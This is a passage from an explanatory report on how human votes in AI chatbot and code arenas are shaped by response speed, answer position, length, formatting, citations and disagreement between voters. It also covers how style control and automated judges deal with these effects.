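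Slower answers won about as often as faster ones. When only delays caused by congestion were counted, answers lost 2 points for each doubling of time, with a margin of error from a 5.4-point loss to a 1.4-point gain. This rules out a large benefit from slowness, but not a small penalty.

The delay had a clearer effect on whether visitors asked a second question. About 23% did, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from very long waits. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth.

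Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who used ChatGPT for free in exchange for sharing their transcripts. Across 4.4 million replies, users were less likely to send another message when the reply was slow. The evidence is weaker for newer models because the estimate based on congestion shows no clear effect for GPT-4 and its successors.

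If both answers take two minutes to appear, the visitor still votes for the better one, so the ranking doesn't reflect their frustration with the wait.

### Visible effort or easier reading

Two explanations fit the results. The first is that people give credit for work they can see. In experiments by Buell and Norton, which Chen and colleagues cite, users of a simulated travel site valued the same search results more when they watched the site search for them. Once they could see the search, waiting longer did not make them value the results more. If so, an answer that fills the screen instantly looks as if no work went into it.

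The other explanation is that gradual text is easier to follow, because readers can keep up with words as they arrive but are tempted to skim a full block. In a laboratory experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people rated writing highest when it appeared slightly faster than they could read it. The effect was small, though, and much less than a fall from 57% to 29%.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether readers prefer gradual text because it suggests effort or because it is easier to read. Everyone would see the same answer, either unfolding at a readable pace or arriving mostly in a final burst, and half of the readers would be told that software sets the pace regardless of the work done. This information should weaken the preference if it comes from apparent effort, but make little difference if it comes from ease of reading.

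Part of the penalty for instant answers comes from contrast with the answer beside them. Fresh answers, which voters see being written, received a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time when shown beside another fresh answer. The rate for replays, which appear instantly, was 3.0 points lower beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower even beside another replay.

### How far the result reaches

The 1,005 decisive votes are enough to establish that the effect exists, but too few to show clearly where it is strongest. The penalty appears to grow with length, from 19 points for short answers to 48 for long ones, but the margins of error are wide and a more direct test of the trend was inconclusive.

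The prompts are also unusual. A question could have a stored answer only if someone had already asked it, and the ten most common prompts account for 62% of the eligible answers, with one accounting for 19%. Many of the prompts are short questions or school exercises. Removing the prompt with the most votes leaves the estimate at 24.3 points, so no single question produces the result. However, users with long, original requests may behave differently.

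A visitor who asked the same question twice, or who sat next to a classmate who had asked it, might also have recognised the stored answer and marked it down for that reason. The random draw doesn't rule this out, because every replay is a copy of an earlier answer. The effect of instant display alone could therefore be smaller than 25.8 points.

### Order and delay in Copilot Arena

The position of an answer can matter even more than its timing. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the code editor VS Code that shows programmers two suggestions for the next piece of code as they type, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and the extension counts either as a vote. In three months it collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users.

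Programmers chose the top suggestion 86% of the time, although the software put the models in random order. That makes the top position worth about 315 points on the arena scale, while the best and worst of the ten models were about 38 points apart in the published ranking. The true gap between them is perhaps twice that, because the ranking formula didn't account for position, and such lopsided votes make the models look more alike than they are.

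Random order keeps the bias toward the top suggestion from favouring any one model, but when votes split 86–14 between top and bottom, each carries only about half as much information as it would in an even split. An early post on Arena's site, from when the top suggestion's share was 82%, shows that the remaining information comes mainly from how often programmers accept a model's suggestion when it is at the bottom. They accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Flash at almost the same rate at the top, 86.7% and 85%, but at 23.4% and 12.8% at the bottom.

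It is unclear how many people who pressed Tab had read both suggestions. People took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top suggestion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one, which Chi, Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the choice was not automatic. But 6 seconds is enough to read one short suggestion and accept it. In their data, people who chose the bottom suggestion took longer when the two were similar, as they would if they were comparing them, but people who chose the top one did not.

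*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by keeping only the votes for the second suggestion, since those voters had probably looked past the first. This discards most of the data, including careful votes for the first suggestion. The voter's choice is then the second suggestion in every remaining pair, so an automated judge that always picked the second would score perfectly unless the order were shuffled again.

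Copilot Arena also shows both suggestions only when both are ready, so programmers wait for the slower model in each pair. The longer they waited, the less likely they were to accept either suggestion. The team responded by pairing models in a way that cut the median delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. As on compar:IA, delay reduced activity more clearly than it changed which model people preferred.

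### Ways to even out delivery

Whether delivery is a bias depends on what a ranking is for. A developer who wants to know which model writes better text should treat it as one, but someone choosing a chatbot for daily use may reasonably care how quickly it responds. The replays don't belong in either ranking, because the arena's storage system caused them and a customer of the same model would not have seen them. They also harm training data, because a reward model is trained only on the text, and its labels would favor an answer in one battle and reject the same words in another.

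One remedy is to hold back both outputs until both are ready, as Zhuo and colleagues do in BigCodeArena. The compar:IA data give some support for treating both sides alike, since the left answer won 49% of decisive votes when both were replays, about the same as when both were fresh. Holding back outputs suits programs, which visitors can't use until they are complete, but it suits long text less well because visitors have nothing to read while waiting. On compar:IA, the slower of the two answers took a median of 26 seconds, and longer waits could drive some visitors away before they vote.

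For text, an arena could instead show both answers at the same readable pace. People could then start reading early, and a stored answer would look like a new one. The October 2026 fix on compar:IA is only a partial solution because it lets each answer stream at its own speed. A very fast model could still fill the screen almost as quickly as a replay did, and nobody knows at what speed the penalty begins. Slowing an answer down also takes more of the visitor's time. Chen and colleagues note that a slower display might help people read or might only raise their opinion of the answer, and they recommend testing which it does.

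Operators can also correct the scores afterwards. Chi, Chen and colleagues added response time and length to their ranking formula, and the broad tiers of models stayed the same. The estimated effect of response time was slightly negative, with a margin of error that just reached zero. To make such a correction, an arena must record how each answer appeared, including whether it was replayed from storage. compar:IA's public data already mark the replays, so anyone who recalculates its ranking or trains on its votes can leave those battles out.

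## Which features of an output win votes besides its correctness?

Answers win more votes when they are longer, use more bold text and headings, sound warmer, vary their vocabulary or cite more sources. It is much less clear whether these features cause the extra votes. A long answer may also be more complete, and a strong model may use headings because it has organised its answer well. The replays on compar:IA separated delivery from content by keeping the words the same. To account for length and formatting, arenas mainly use style control, a statistical adjustment to the ranking formula.

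### How style control works

Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each feature. For length alone, the formula becomes

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a − w × d) / 400))

Here a and b are the two models' scores, d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and w is the weight given to length, in points. The operator estimates w and the scores together from the votes.

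LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the method there. It measures length in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, and sets

d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An extra 20 tokens therefore matters a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (d = 0.33) and hardly at all when they have 500 and 520 (d = 0.02).

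Here is an example with invented numbers. Models A and B meet 2,000 times.

| Battles | Length of A's answer | Length of B's answer | d | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 tokens | 500 tokens | 0 | 543 |
| 1,000 | 600 tokens | 400 tokens | 0.2 | 600 |

A won 1,143 of 2,000 battles, or 57%, which gives it a lead of 50 points under the plain formula. With the length term, A leads by 30 points when the answers are equally long and by 70 when A's is longer. The extra 40 points equal w times d, and d is 0.2, so w is 200. A's style-controlled lead is 30 points, the lead the formula predicts for answers of equal length.

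If model A had written 600 tokens and model B 400 in every battle, the votes between them alone could not separate the effect of length from the strength of the models. A real leaderboard handles this by estimating a single weight for length from all its models at once, assuming that length affects votes equally for every model.

### Length, formatting and tone on Arena

LMSYS controlled for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and put all four on a common scale. A difference of one standard deviation in length, which is fairly typical between two answers, corresponded to about 43 points, compared with 3 to 5 for each formatting feature. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists more than tripled, because longer answers contain more lists and the weight then included part of the effect of length.

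The adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose high rank had puzzled users, from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. It raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

In April 2025, LMArena added emoji and tone to the features it studied, using an AI model to sort each answer into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, which LMArena suggests is probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

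Those win rates make tone look more important than it is, because they ignore which models wrote the answers and how long the answers were. Once the formula included all the factors, no tone had more than a fifth of the weight of length, and the number of emoji had almost none. The ranking still changed, with Grok 3 and an experimental Llama 4 falling and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rising. Meta had customised that Llama 4 to win human preference, according to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

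Other operators have found the same preference for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers an arena inside the company's own chat application, where an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. Scale AI also found that slower answers won more often, but warned that something it had not measured could explain the link. The much larger analysis of compar:IA found no such link.

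Arena's own weights were fairly stable between April and July 2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Style control now appears to be the default on Arena's text leaderboard. In October 2026, LLM Reference, a site that tracks leaderboards, labelled the style-controlled ranking the default view and listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1528. The model's score in the November top ten differs by only one point, so the November table was probably style-controlled too.

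In August 2025 Arena made the plain formula the default on its search leaderboard, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

### What won votes on compar:IA

The most detailed analysis of these features, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses French votes from 137,293 decisive battles on compar:IA, where Zilinskas works. It measures only the text on screen when the user voted, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards. Its ranking covers 116 models.

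The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation advantage in each feature raised the odds of winning, after allowing for which models were competing.

| Feature | Measured alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
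| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

These effects on votes are modest. An 11% rise in the odds gives one of two otherwise equal models 52.6% of the votes, a lead of about 18 rating points, and a 16.8% rise gives it 53.9%, a lead of about 27 points.

Most of the formatting figures shrink from left to right because the features occur together. With everything included, the estimate for lists could be due to chance. Bold text and vocabulary variety held up best. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of different words in a moving 50-word window, which barely depends on answer length. Technical terms also raise this share, so they do not call it richness, but the effect remained when they left out capitalised words to exclude most names.

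Length seems to matter less here than it did for LMSYS, but the two figures are not comparable. Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference in tokens instead of the relative one. They also included a second measure of vocabulary that automatically falls as a text gets longer, so it captures part of the effect of length. A one-standard-deviation advantage in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% in battles between short answers, but by only 6.3% in battles between long ones.

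Bold text seemed to matter less to voters who had talked to the models for longer. In the full analysis, it raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one message and by 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of vocabulary variety hardly changed (16.2% and 13.7%). Perhaps bold text shapes first impressions and matters less once people see how each model handles corrections and follow-up questions. But users choose whether to continue, so the difference may instead come from who continues and what they ask.

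### How far the ranking moves

Adding the style features hardly improved the formula's predictions of votes. With formatting alone, it predicted the winner correctly in 63.5% of the battles, and adding length and language raised that to 64.2%. Yet the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Many models have nearly the same score, so a shift that would change few votes can move a model past dozens of others.

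compar:IA turns style control on by default, and its public leaderboard showed even larger changes. On July 27, 2026, switching the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was 4th either way.

We can't conclude that style control works just because many people would find a list with GPT-5.3 at the top more believable. Zilinskas and colleagues tested it by comparing the rankings with seven capability benchmarks, which grade answers without using votes. If style control removed a bias unrelated to ability, the adjusted ranking should agree with the benchmarks better than the raw ranking does, but it agreed slightly less with all seven. The correlation with the broadest benchmark, Epoch AI's index of capabilities, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after controlling for everything.

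None of these drops is statistically clear, and each benchmark covered only 10 to 38 of the models. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved the most on the public leaderboard, were not in the comparison with Epoch AI's index. The test therefore does not support the claim that control reveals ability, but it is too weak to refute the claim.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Voters also reward citations, which chatbots that search the web add to their answers. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on 13 such systems in seven weeks. Using the same kind of formula as LMSYS, they found a weight of 0.209 on the number of citations and 0.334 on length, compared with LMSYS's weight of 0.249 on length in ordinary chat.

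An AI pipeline then checked the citations in about 800 conversations. It split each answer into claims, retrieved the page cited for each claim and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same weight, at 0.285 and 0.273. The number of contradicting citations had no clear effect on votes.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users may be swayed by the mere presence of citations. That is plausible, since a voter has to open a link to find out whether it supports the claim. However, an AI model labelled the citations, and the irrelevant ones include cases where the answer drew an inference slightly beyond its source, which a reader might accept. A thorough answer also makes more claims and so has more citations of every kind, which could raise both weights even among voters who never look at the links.

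Citing technical sites, community blogs or social media was also associated with more wins, and citing Wikipedia with fewer. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers, they found that Wikipedia was often too broad for the question or out of date. In one battle over sports news, the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information, so the choice of source reflected a real difference in quality.

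### Looks and function in generated apps

Style control doesn't carry over easily to programs. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it, but its web development leaderboard has no style-controlled version. Counting headings and bold passages makes little sense for a program such as a chess game, and voters who only play the game never see how long its code is.

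WebDev Arena's system prompt, which Epoch AI reproduces, told each model that it was an expert React engineer and "also a great UI/UX designer" (a designer of interfaces). Voters who chose the more attractive app were therefore rewarding something the arena had requested, even if their own prompts asked only for a working game.

There is little evidence on how voters weigh looks against function. An app that visibly fails to load loses, but it is unclear how voters judge an attractive app with a fault that takes some use to discover. The comparison of app builders by Ortiz and colleagues does not answer this because it did not vary looks separately from ease of use. In Ebert's 3D arena, the more vivid format had an advantage, but the objects had no function that could fail.

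Tuch and colleagues varied looks and usability independently, but each participant rated a single online shop and had to use it, while arena voters choose between two apps and may barely use either. The same design would work in an arena if an operator took a game with a known fault and its repaired version, gave each a plain and a polished look, and presented voters with random pairs of the four. The votes would show how far polish makes up for a broken feature.

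### Bias or quality

Critics of the raw rankings see these features as a bias that rankings should remove. LMSYS gives the example of an accurate but terse model competing with a less accurate one that writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. Critics can point to irrelevant citations that win votes, and to replayed answers on compar:IA, which voters marked as incorrect more often than the same text when it was fresh. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and AI models answers with deliberate flaws and concluded that the judges were biased in how they rated factual errors.

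A practical argument for style control is that it reduces developers' incentive to climb the leaderboard by adding bold text, which is easier than improving accuracy. Style control doesn't change the votes, however, so a reward model trained on them will still learn to prefer longer answers unless its developers correct for this.

The opposing view is that formatting and length are part of a good answer. Headings help readers find things, and leaving out a step to keep an explanation short makes it worse. Zilinskas and colleagues cite an analysis of 103 studies of teaching materials, which found that cues such as headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they had learned.

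The votes offer some evidence that people reward length and formatting when they suit the request, because the effects of both depend on the task. In the French data, code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on programming requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing requests. In Search Arena, length carried less than half as much weight for simple factual questions as it did overall. If voters simply liked more text and formatting, these effects would probably not vary so much. The French figures, however, rest on a rough sorting of prompts by keyword.

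The regression cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict the same votes. In the invented example, A won 54.3% of the battles when the answers were equally long and 60% when its own was longer, and the formula gives length a weight of 200 under either explanation. If voters were impressed by the extra length, A's fair lead is 30 points. If A's answers were longer when they contained more correct information, its fair lead is 50 points and the adjustment has wrongly removed 20.

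Including a score for every model helps with only part of this problem. It keeps the wins of strong models that always write long answers from being attributed to length. In the French data, the effect of bold text fell from 29.1% to 11.0% when the formula accounted for which model wrote each answer. But a single model's answers also vary in length, and the longer ones may be better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

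The regression shows how much a model's rank depends on the treatment of style. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's 4th place on compar:IA did not depend on this treatment, while GPT-5.3's rank depended on it almost entirely. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use may want the raw ranking, because they will read the formatted answers themselves, while a developer whose software discards the formatting may prefer the adjusted one.

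An arena could test whether formatting itself wins votes by showing the same answer with its formatting to some voters and as plain text to others, chosen at random. Arenas can already change how answers are displayed. Miroyan and colleagues, for example, switched off a search model's citations when they entered it in the ordinary text arena, to avoid biasing the votes. If the plain-text version lost more often, formatting would be the cause. Whether to call that a bias would still depend on whether the formatting helped people understand the answer, which researchers would have to check by testing readers on what they had read.

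## How often would another person cast the same vote?

In studies where several people judged the same pair of outputs without shared written criteria, two judges picked the same winner between about 62% and 91% of the time. Arenas rarely produce such figures because visitors write their own prompts, so each battle normally gets one vote. Researchers have to collect the second vote separately.

### Agreement beyond chance

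Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two people give the same answer. Suppose Ana and Ben each look at 100 pairs of websites and pick the same site in 62 of them. Their raw agreement is 62%, but two people clicking at random would also agree on about 50. Kappa, a standard measure in statistics, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ana and Ben's kappa is (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.24. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If there were also a tie button, and people used all three options equally often, chance agreement would fall to 33% and the same 62% agreement would give a kappa of 0.43.

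Chance agreement rises when people favour one position. Programmers using Copilot Arena accepted the top suggestion 86% of the time. Two programmers who each picked the top suggestion at that rate without reading either one would agree on about 76% of pairs (0.86² + 0.14²), but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.

### Carelessness, hard cases and taste

Two people may vote differently because one of them didn't look properly, because the outputs are so close that even careful people waver, or because they want different things. For example, one may like dark screens and the other light ones.

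An operator can filter out careless voters and collect more votes to average out wavering on hard cases. Neither step resolves differences in taste, because more votes only give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer each output.

Some researchers show voters the same pair twice as an attention check. This also helps show whether people disagree because of taste, since careless or undecided voters will often change their answer, while voters with settled tastes will repeat theirs.

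### Twenty people and the same 600 pairs

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) measured disagreement by having 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of phone screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced four versions of each of 100 screens, and each participant compared every version with the other three. Participants could rate one screen better or much better than the other, but could not declare a tie.

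On average, two participants chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.248. Agreement depended on the kind of screen:

| Kind of screen | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|
| Forms | 72% |
| Lists, phone diallers, search pages | 66–68% |
| Terms pages, cameras, media players, logins | 54–57% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the low figures to visually complex screens with many functions. That explanation fits a media player better than a login page, which usually has two fields and a button. People may also have disagreed because the versions were nearly alike. They said "much better" least often on the kinds of screen where they agreed least.

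Carelessness would have to be extreme to produce these numbers by itself. If all 20 people had the same preferences and differed only because some votes were random, half of all votes would have to be random to bring agreement down to 62.4%. Both votes in a comparison would then be genuine 25% of the time, and those would always agree. In the other 75%, at least one vote would be random, so the two would agree half the time, which adds 37.5% for a total of 62.5%.

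The participants did share some preferences. If everyone had chosen at random, about 300 of the 600 pairs would have split 10–10 or 11–9, but Peng and colleagues found 106 such pairs.

Thirteen of the participants later explained their choices on those 106 pairs, and many of their explanations suggest differences in taste. On a screen offering a paid upgrade, some preferred a light theme and others a dark one. On the main screen of a Bible app, some wanted a large decorative picture and others a plain layout that put the functions first. With cameras, some preferred a single clear button and others wanted to see more of the modes.

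In their 2026 follow-up, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng and colleagues tested whether these differences hold across prompts. They randomly split the prompts in half 500 times and scored each person's explanations separately in each half. People who stressed readability over polish in one half also did so in the other, with a median correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.84 for simple against complete screens, 0.68 for the use of pictures and 0.53 for light against dark themes. These figures rest on 7 to 13 people and describe the reasons people gave, which may not be the real reasons for their choices. Still, people clicking at random would not keep giving the same reasons.

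The follow-up almost certainly describes the same votes as the first paper, so it is not a second measurement of agreement. Peng and colleagues present its 12,000 choices as a new dataset, but the two papers have the same number of people and pairs, the same two models, the same number of written explanations (1,378), and the same results to the last published digit.

But the two papers describe the voters differently. The 2025 paper calls them professional designers with at least a year of experience. The 2026 paper says they ranged from students who had taken one introductory course to people whose jobs involve design. If the later description is right, some of the disagreement may be between beginners and professionals, and the data are weaker evidence that trained designers disagree this much.

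### A ceiling for automated judges

If people disagree, an automated judge that gives everyone the same answer cannot match all of their votes, so the agreement rate limits how many it can match.

Take one pair of screens, and let p be the share of people who prefer the more popular one. A judge that always names the popular screen matches a randomly chosen person with probability p. Two randomly chosen people agree if both prefer the popular screen or both prefer the other one, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². If every pair divides people equally, then

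p² + (1 − p)² = 0.624

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.624 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + √0.248) / 2 = 0.749

So even a perfect predictor of the majority would match a single vote at most 75% of the time. The same formula gives the maximum for other levels of agreement.

| Agreement between two people | Most votes a judge can match |
|---|---|
| 55% | 66% |
| 62.4% | 75% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% |

This is an upper limit because real pairs don't all divide people equally. At the other extreme, everyone would agree on 24.8% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two people would still agree 62.4% of the time (24.8% plus half of 75.2%), but the judge would also match only 62.4% of votes, because it can't beat chance on an evenly split pair. The best possible score on these 600 pairs therefore lies between 62.4% and 75%.

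In the follow-up, participants sided with the majority 66.9% of the time when they said one screen was better, and 77.7% of the time when they said it was much better. Weighted by how often people used each option, the average is about 69.5%. A judge that matches 65% of such votes is therefore close to the best possible, even though 65% looks low.

The formula also gives a minimum for voter agreement when a model's accuracy is known. The largest reward model tested on Code Arena's games matched 71.4% of votes, which implies that two voters on the same game would agree at least 59% of the time, though they might agree far more often. Until someone collects second votes on those battles, we can't tell whether 71.4% is near the highest rate a model could reach or well below it.

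The 75% limit applies only to the 600 pairs it came from. Both screens in a pair came from the same request and one of two strong models, so the differences were often small. The participants had to choose even when they saw no difference, and they judged only how the screens looked, so crashes couldn't decide a vote. An arena that pairs strong models with weak ones, or shows programs that sometimes fail, will have more pairs with an obvious winner.

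*FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with a higher ceiling. Eleven models designed app screens in Figma, a program that professional designers use, and designers compared the results without knowing which model made them. Three AI models also scored each design against 22 written criteria. Designers chose the higher-scoring design in 76.6% of comparisons, slightly above the 75% ceiling. The design models differed widely in skill, with the best winning 78% of its comparisons and the worst 14%. SenseTime, the company behind the test, has its own model in the middle of the ranking.

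### Second opinions on arena votes

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues checked votes from 160 Chatbot Arena battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama 2 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two Berkeley graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, rejudged the battles without knowing the models or the original vote. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle.

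| Who is compared | Battles with Llama 2 | Battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute the experts' disagreements mostly to prompts with no right answer, where either response could be called better. They attribute the crowd's somewhat lower agreement mainly to voters who missed factual errors. Missed errors are a plausible explanation for Llama 2, where the experts agreed with each other much more than with the crowd. They fit the GPT-3.5 Turbo results less well, because the second expert agreed with the crowd more often than with the first expert.

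The raw agreement figures also make voters look more consistent than they were, because one model won most of the battles. The crowd preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 in 81.2% of battles, and the first expert did so in 89.4%. If they had voted independently at those rates, they would have agreed on about 75% of battles (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), but they agreed on 72.8%. They agreed about which model was better overall, but there is no sign that they agreed about which battles Llama 2 won. This is a rough calculation, since the paper does not explain how it counted ties.

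For a leaderboard, agreement on which model is better matters most, and the crowd and both experts put GPT-4 Turbo ahead of both rivals. The crowd gave it a smaller lead over Llama 2, with an 81.2% win rate that corresponds to 254 rating points, compared with 329 and 370 for the experts. Random votes cause this kind of shrinkage. Disagreement about the exceptions, where the weaker model gives the better answer, matters more for training a reward model.

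Agreement was lower on web apps, at least when people had no written criteria. For *WEBDEVJUDGE*, Li and colleagues had two experts, both co-authors, re-judge 100 WebDev Arena battles. With ties counted, the experts agreed with each other on 65.0% of battles and with the original voters on 53.0%.

Most of this disagreement was about ties. When ties were left out, the two authors agreed 91.3% of the time. Since they agreed on 65 battles in all, they named opposite winners in at most about 6 of the 35 battles on which they differed. In the rest, one of them called a tie and the other didn't. By the same reasoning, an author and the original voter named opposite winners in at most 15 of 47 disagreements. WebDev Arena's "both bad" button is part of the problem. Li and colleagues point out that people differ over what counts as bad, and that the label can hide the fact that one faulty app was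 clearly better than the other.

They then wrote a checklist for each of 50 requests, with yes-or-no questions about what the user had asked for, how the app looked and how it behaved. Using these checklists, the two annotators agreed on 92.0% of battles, ties included. Each checklist took a person about 20 minutes to write, so an AI model wrote the checklists for the rest of the dataset, with about 30 questions each. A third annotator used the AI-written checklists on the same battles, and agreement was 90.0%.

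Higher agreement does not show that the new labels are more accurate. Two people who answer the same 30 questions, with the same weights, will tend to reach the same verdict even if the questions leave out something the user cared about, because the checklist settles differences of taste in advance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may reflect the views of a small professional group. A person who simply compared the two apps matched those labels 84.6% of the time, so an automated judge that matched them 85% of the time would be doing as well as a human by that standard.

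*FigmaEval* offers better evidence that written criteria can capture what people value. In that study, designers voted on the designs as a whole, so the 22 criteria did not determine their votes. AI judges matched those votes 65.6% of the time when they gave only an overall score, 71.2% when they scored six broad qualities and 76.6% when they used all 22 criteria.

For *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the Hunyuan team at Tencent, which also develops models, took 197 battles between web apps from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. Six more annotators reviewed every vote and corrected those they considered irresponsible, and two others then checked a random fifth. Liu and colleagues do not report how many votes the reviewers changed, which would have directly measured how often a second person disagrees.

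They used the corrected votes to test an automated evaluation. An AI agent explores each app for up to 100 steps, guided by a record of which parts of the code have not yet run. AI judges then score the app's looks, its ease of use and whether it does what the user asked. Humans chose the higher-scoring app in 168 of the 197 battles (85.3%). The rate was 73.8% (48 of 65) when the two scores were almost equal and 90.9% (120 of 132) in the remaining battles, as expected if close battles are harder to judge.

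Among the 50 battles with the widest gaps in score, the evaluation and the human vote differed only once, on a request for a Sudoku game. One app had a polished page but crashed when the player started a game, and the other looked sparse but worked. The voter chose the app that crashed, and the vote stayed the same after the review. The voter may have valued the design more than the game, or may never have tried to start a game.

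The 85.3% is far above the roughly 69% that automated judges reached on ordinary Code Arena votes. Removing careless votes may account for some of the difference. Reviewers who share an employer and a way of working may also have moved the votes toward a common standard, and the sample may have contained more pairs in which one output was clearly better. Tencent has an interest in the outcome because it uses the evaluation to rank 17 models, including two of its own. It has released neither the data nor the code, so outsiders can't repeat the check.

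### Choosing between two outputs or rating each one

Arenas ask for a choice partly because people apply different standards when they rate outputs. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) tested whether choices are more consistent than ratings. They showed 100 people short videos of a talking computer-generated figure whose gestures came from models of differing quality. Each person judged ten pairs of videos twice, once by choosing the video with more human-like movement or calling them equal, and once by rating each video from 1 to 5.

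| Measure | Choosing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between two people | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Reliability of the average of 12 people | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Time per pair | 25 seconds | 31 seconds |

Choices were more consistent on both measures. The kappa here gives partial credit for near misses, so it is not strictly comparable with the 0.248 for phone screens. Choosing may have been faster because only its layout let people play both videos at once. Both methods showed which models made clearly better gestures, and their rankings of individual videos were moderately similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.45.

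Participants in the phone-screen votes could choose "better" or "much better," and they used these grades very differently. One person chose the milder option 6% of the time and another 99.5% of the time. Counting the strength of the preference as part of the answer cut agreement from 62.4% to 38.6% and kappa from 0.248 to 0.114. Strong preferences matched the majority more often than mild ones, so the grades were of some use. But an operator would have to learn each voter's habits before using the grades, which is hard when most visitors vote only a few times.

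AI judges also do better when they compare. In *WEBDEVJUDGE*, 17 models matched the human labels about 10 percentage points more often on average when they saw both apps together than when they graded each app alone on five-point scales. Yes-or-no checklists closed some of that gap when the models graded apps alone. The problem seems to be the scale, which requires the judge to keep a fixed idea of what a 3 or a 4 means.

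Choices offer this consistency but lose information about how good each output is. Wolfert and colleagues warn that "better" does not mean "good," because a poor output will reliably beat a very poor one. An arena's "both bad" button records some of this information, but a ranking that counts those votes as ties discards it. An operator that wants to know whether any of the apps are good enough to use has to ask separately.

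### What an average hides

The table of gestures also shows why an average can be trustworthy when single votes are not. A kappa of 0.23 means that one person's choice is a poor guide to the next person's. Average the choices of 12 people, and another 12 people would give much the same result. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k people, when one person's reliability is r, is

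k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 12 people and r = 0.23, this gives 0.78, close to the measured 0.77. With 20 people and r = 0.248, as in the phone-screen study, it gives 0.87. But even a repeatable average may match the judgments of only a few of the people included in it.

Suppose model A always makes light screens, model B always makes dark ones, and 60% of voters prefer light. A wins 60% of battles and leads by 70 points. A would have the same lead if all voters had the same taste and slightly favoured its screens, each choosing them 60% of the time. In the second case A is the better choice for everyone, but in the first B is the better choice for 40% of voters, so the ranking is wrong for them. More votes would make the 70-point estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two cases. To do that, an operator would need several votes from the same people on similar pairs.

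With three models, differences in taste can produce votes that fit no overall ranking. If a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two-thirds of votes, even though every voter is consistent. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three models the same score, so it predicts a 50% win rate for each pair when one model actually wins 67% of the votes. An operator can detect this by comparing predicted and actual win rates for each pair.

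Training strengthens the effect of averaging. A reward model trained on the 60–40 votes will give light screens a slightly higher reward, and training a generator on that reward pushes it toward making every screen light. The 40% who prefer dark screens would then no longer get any.

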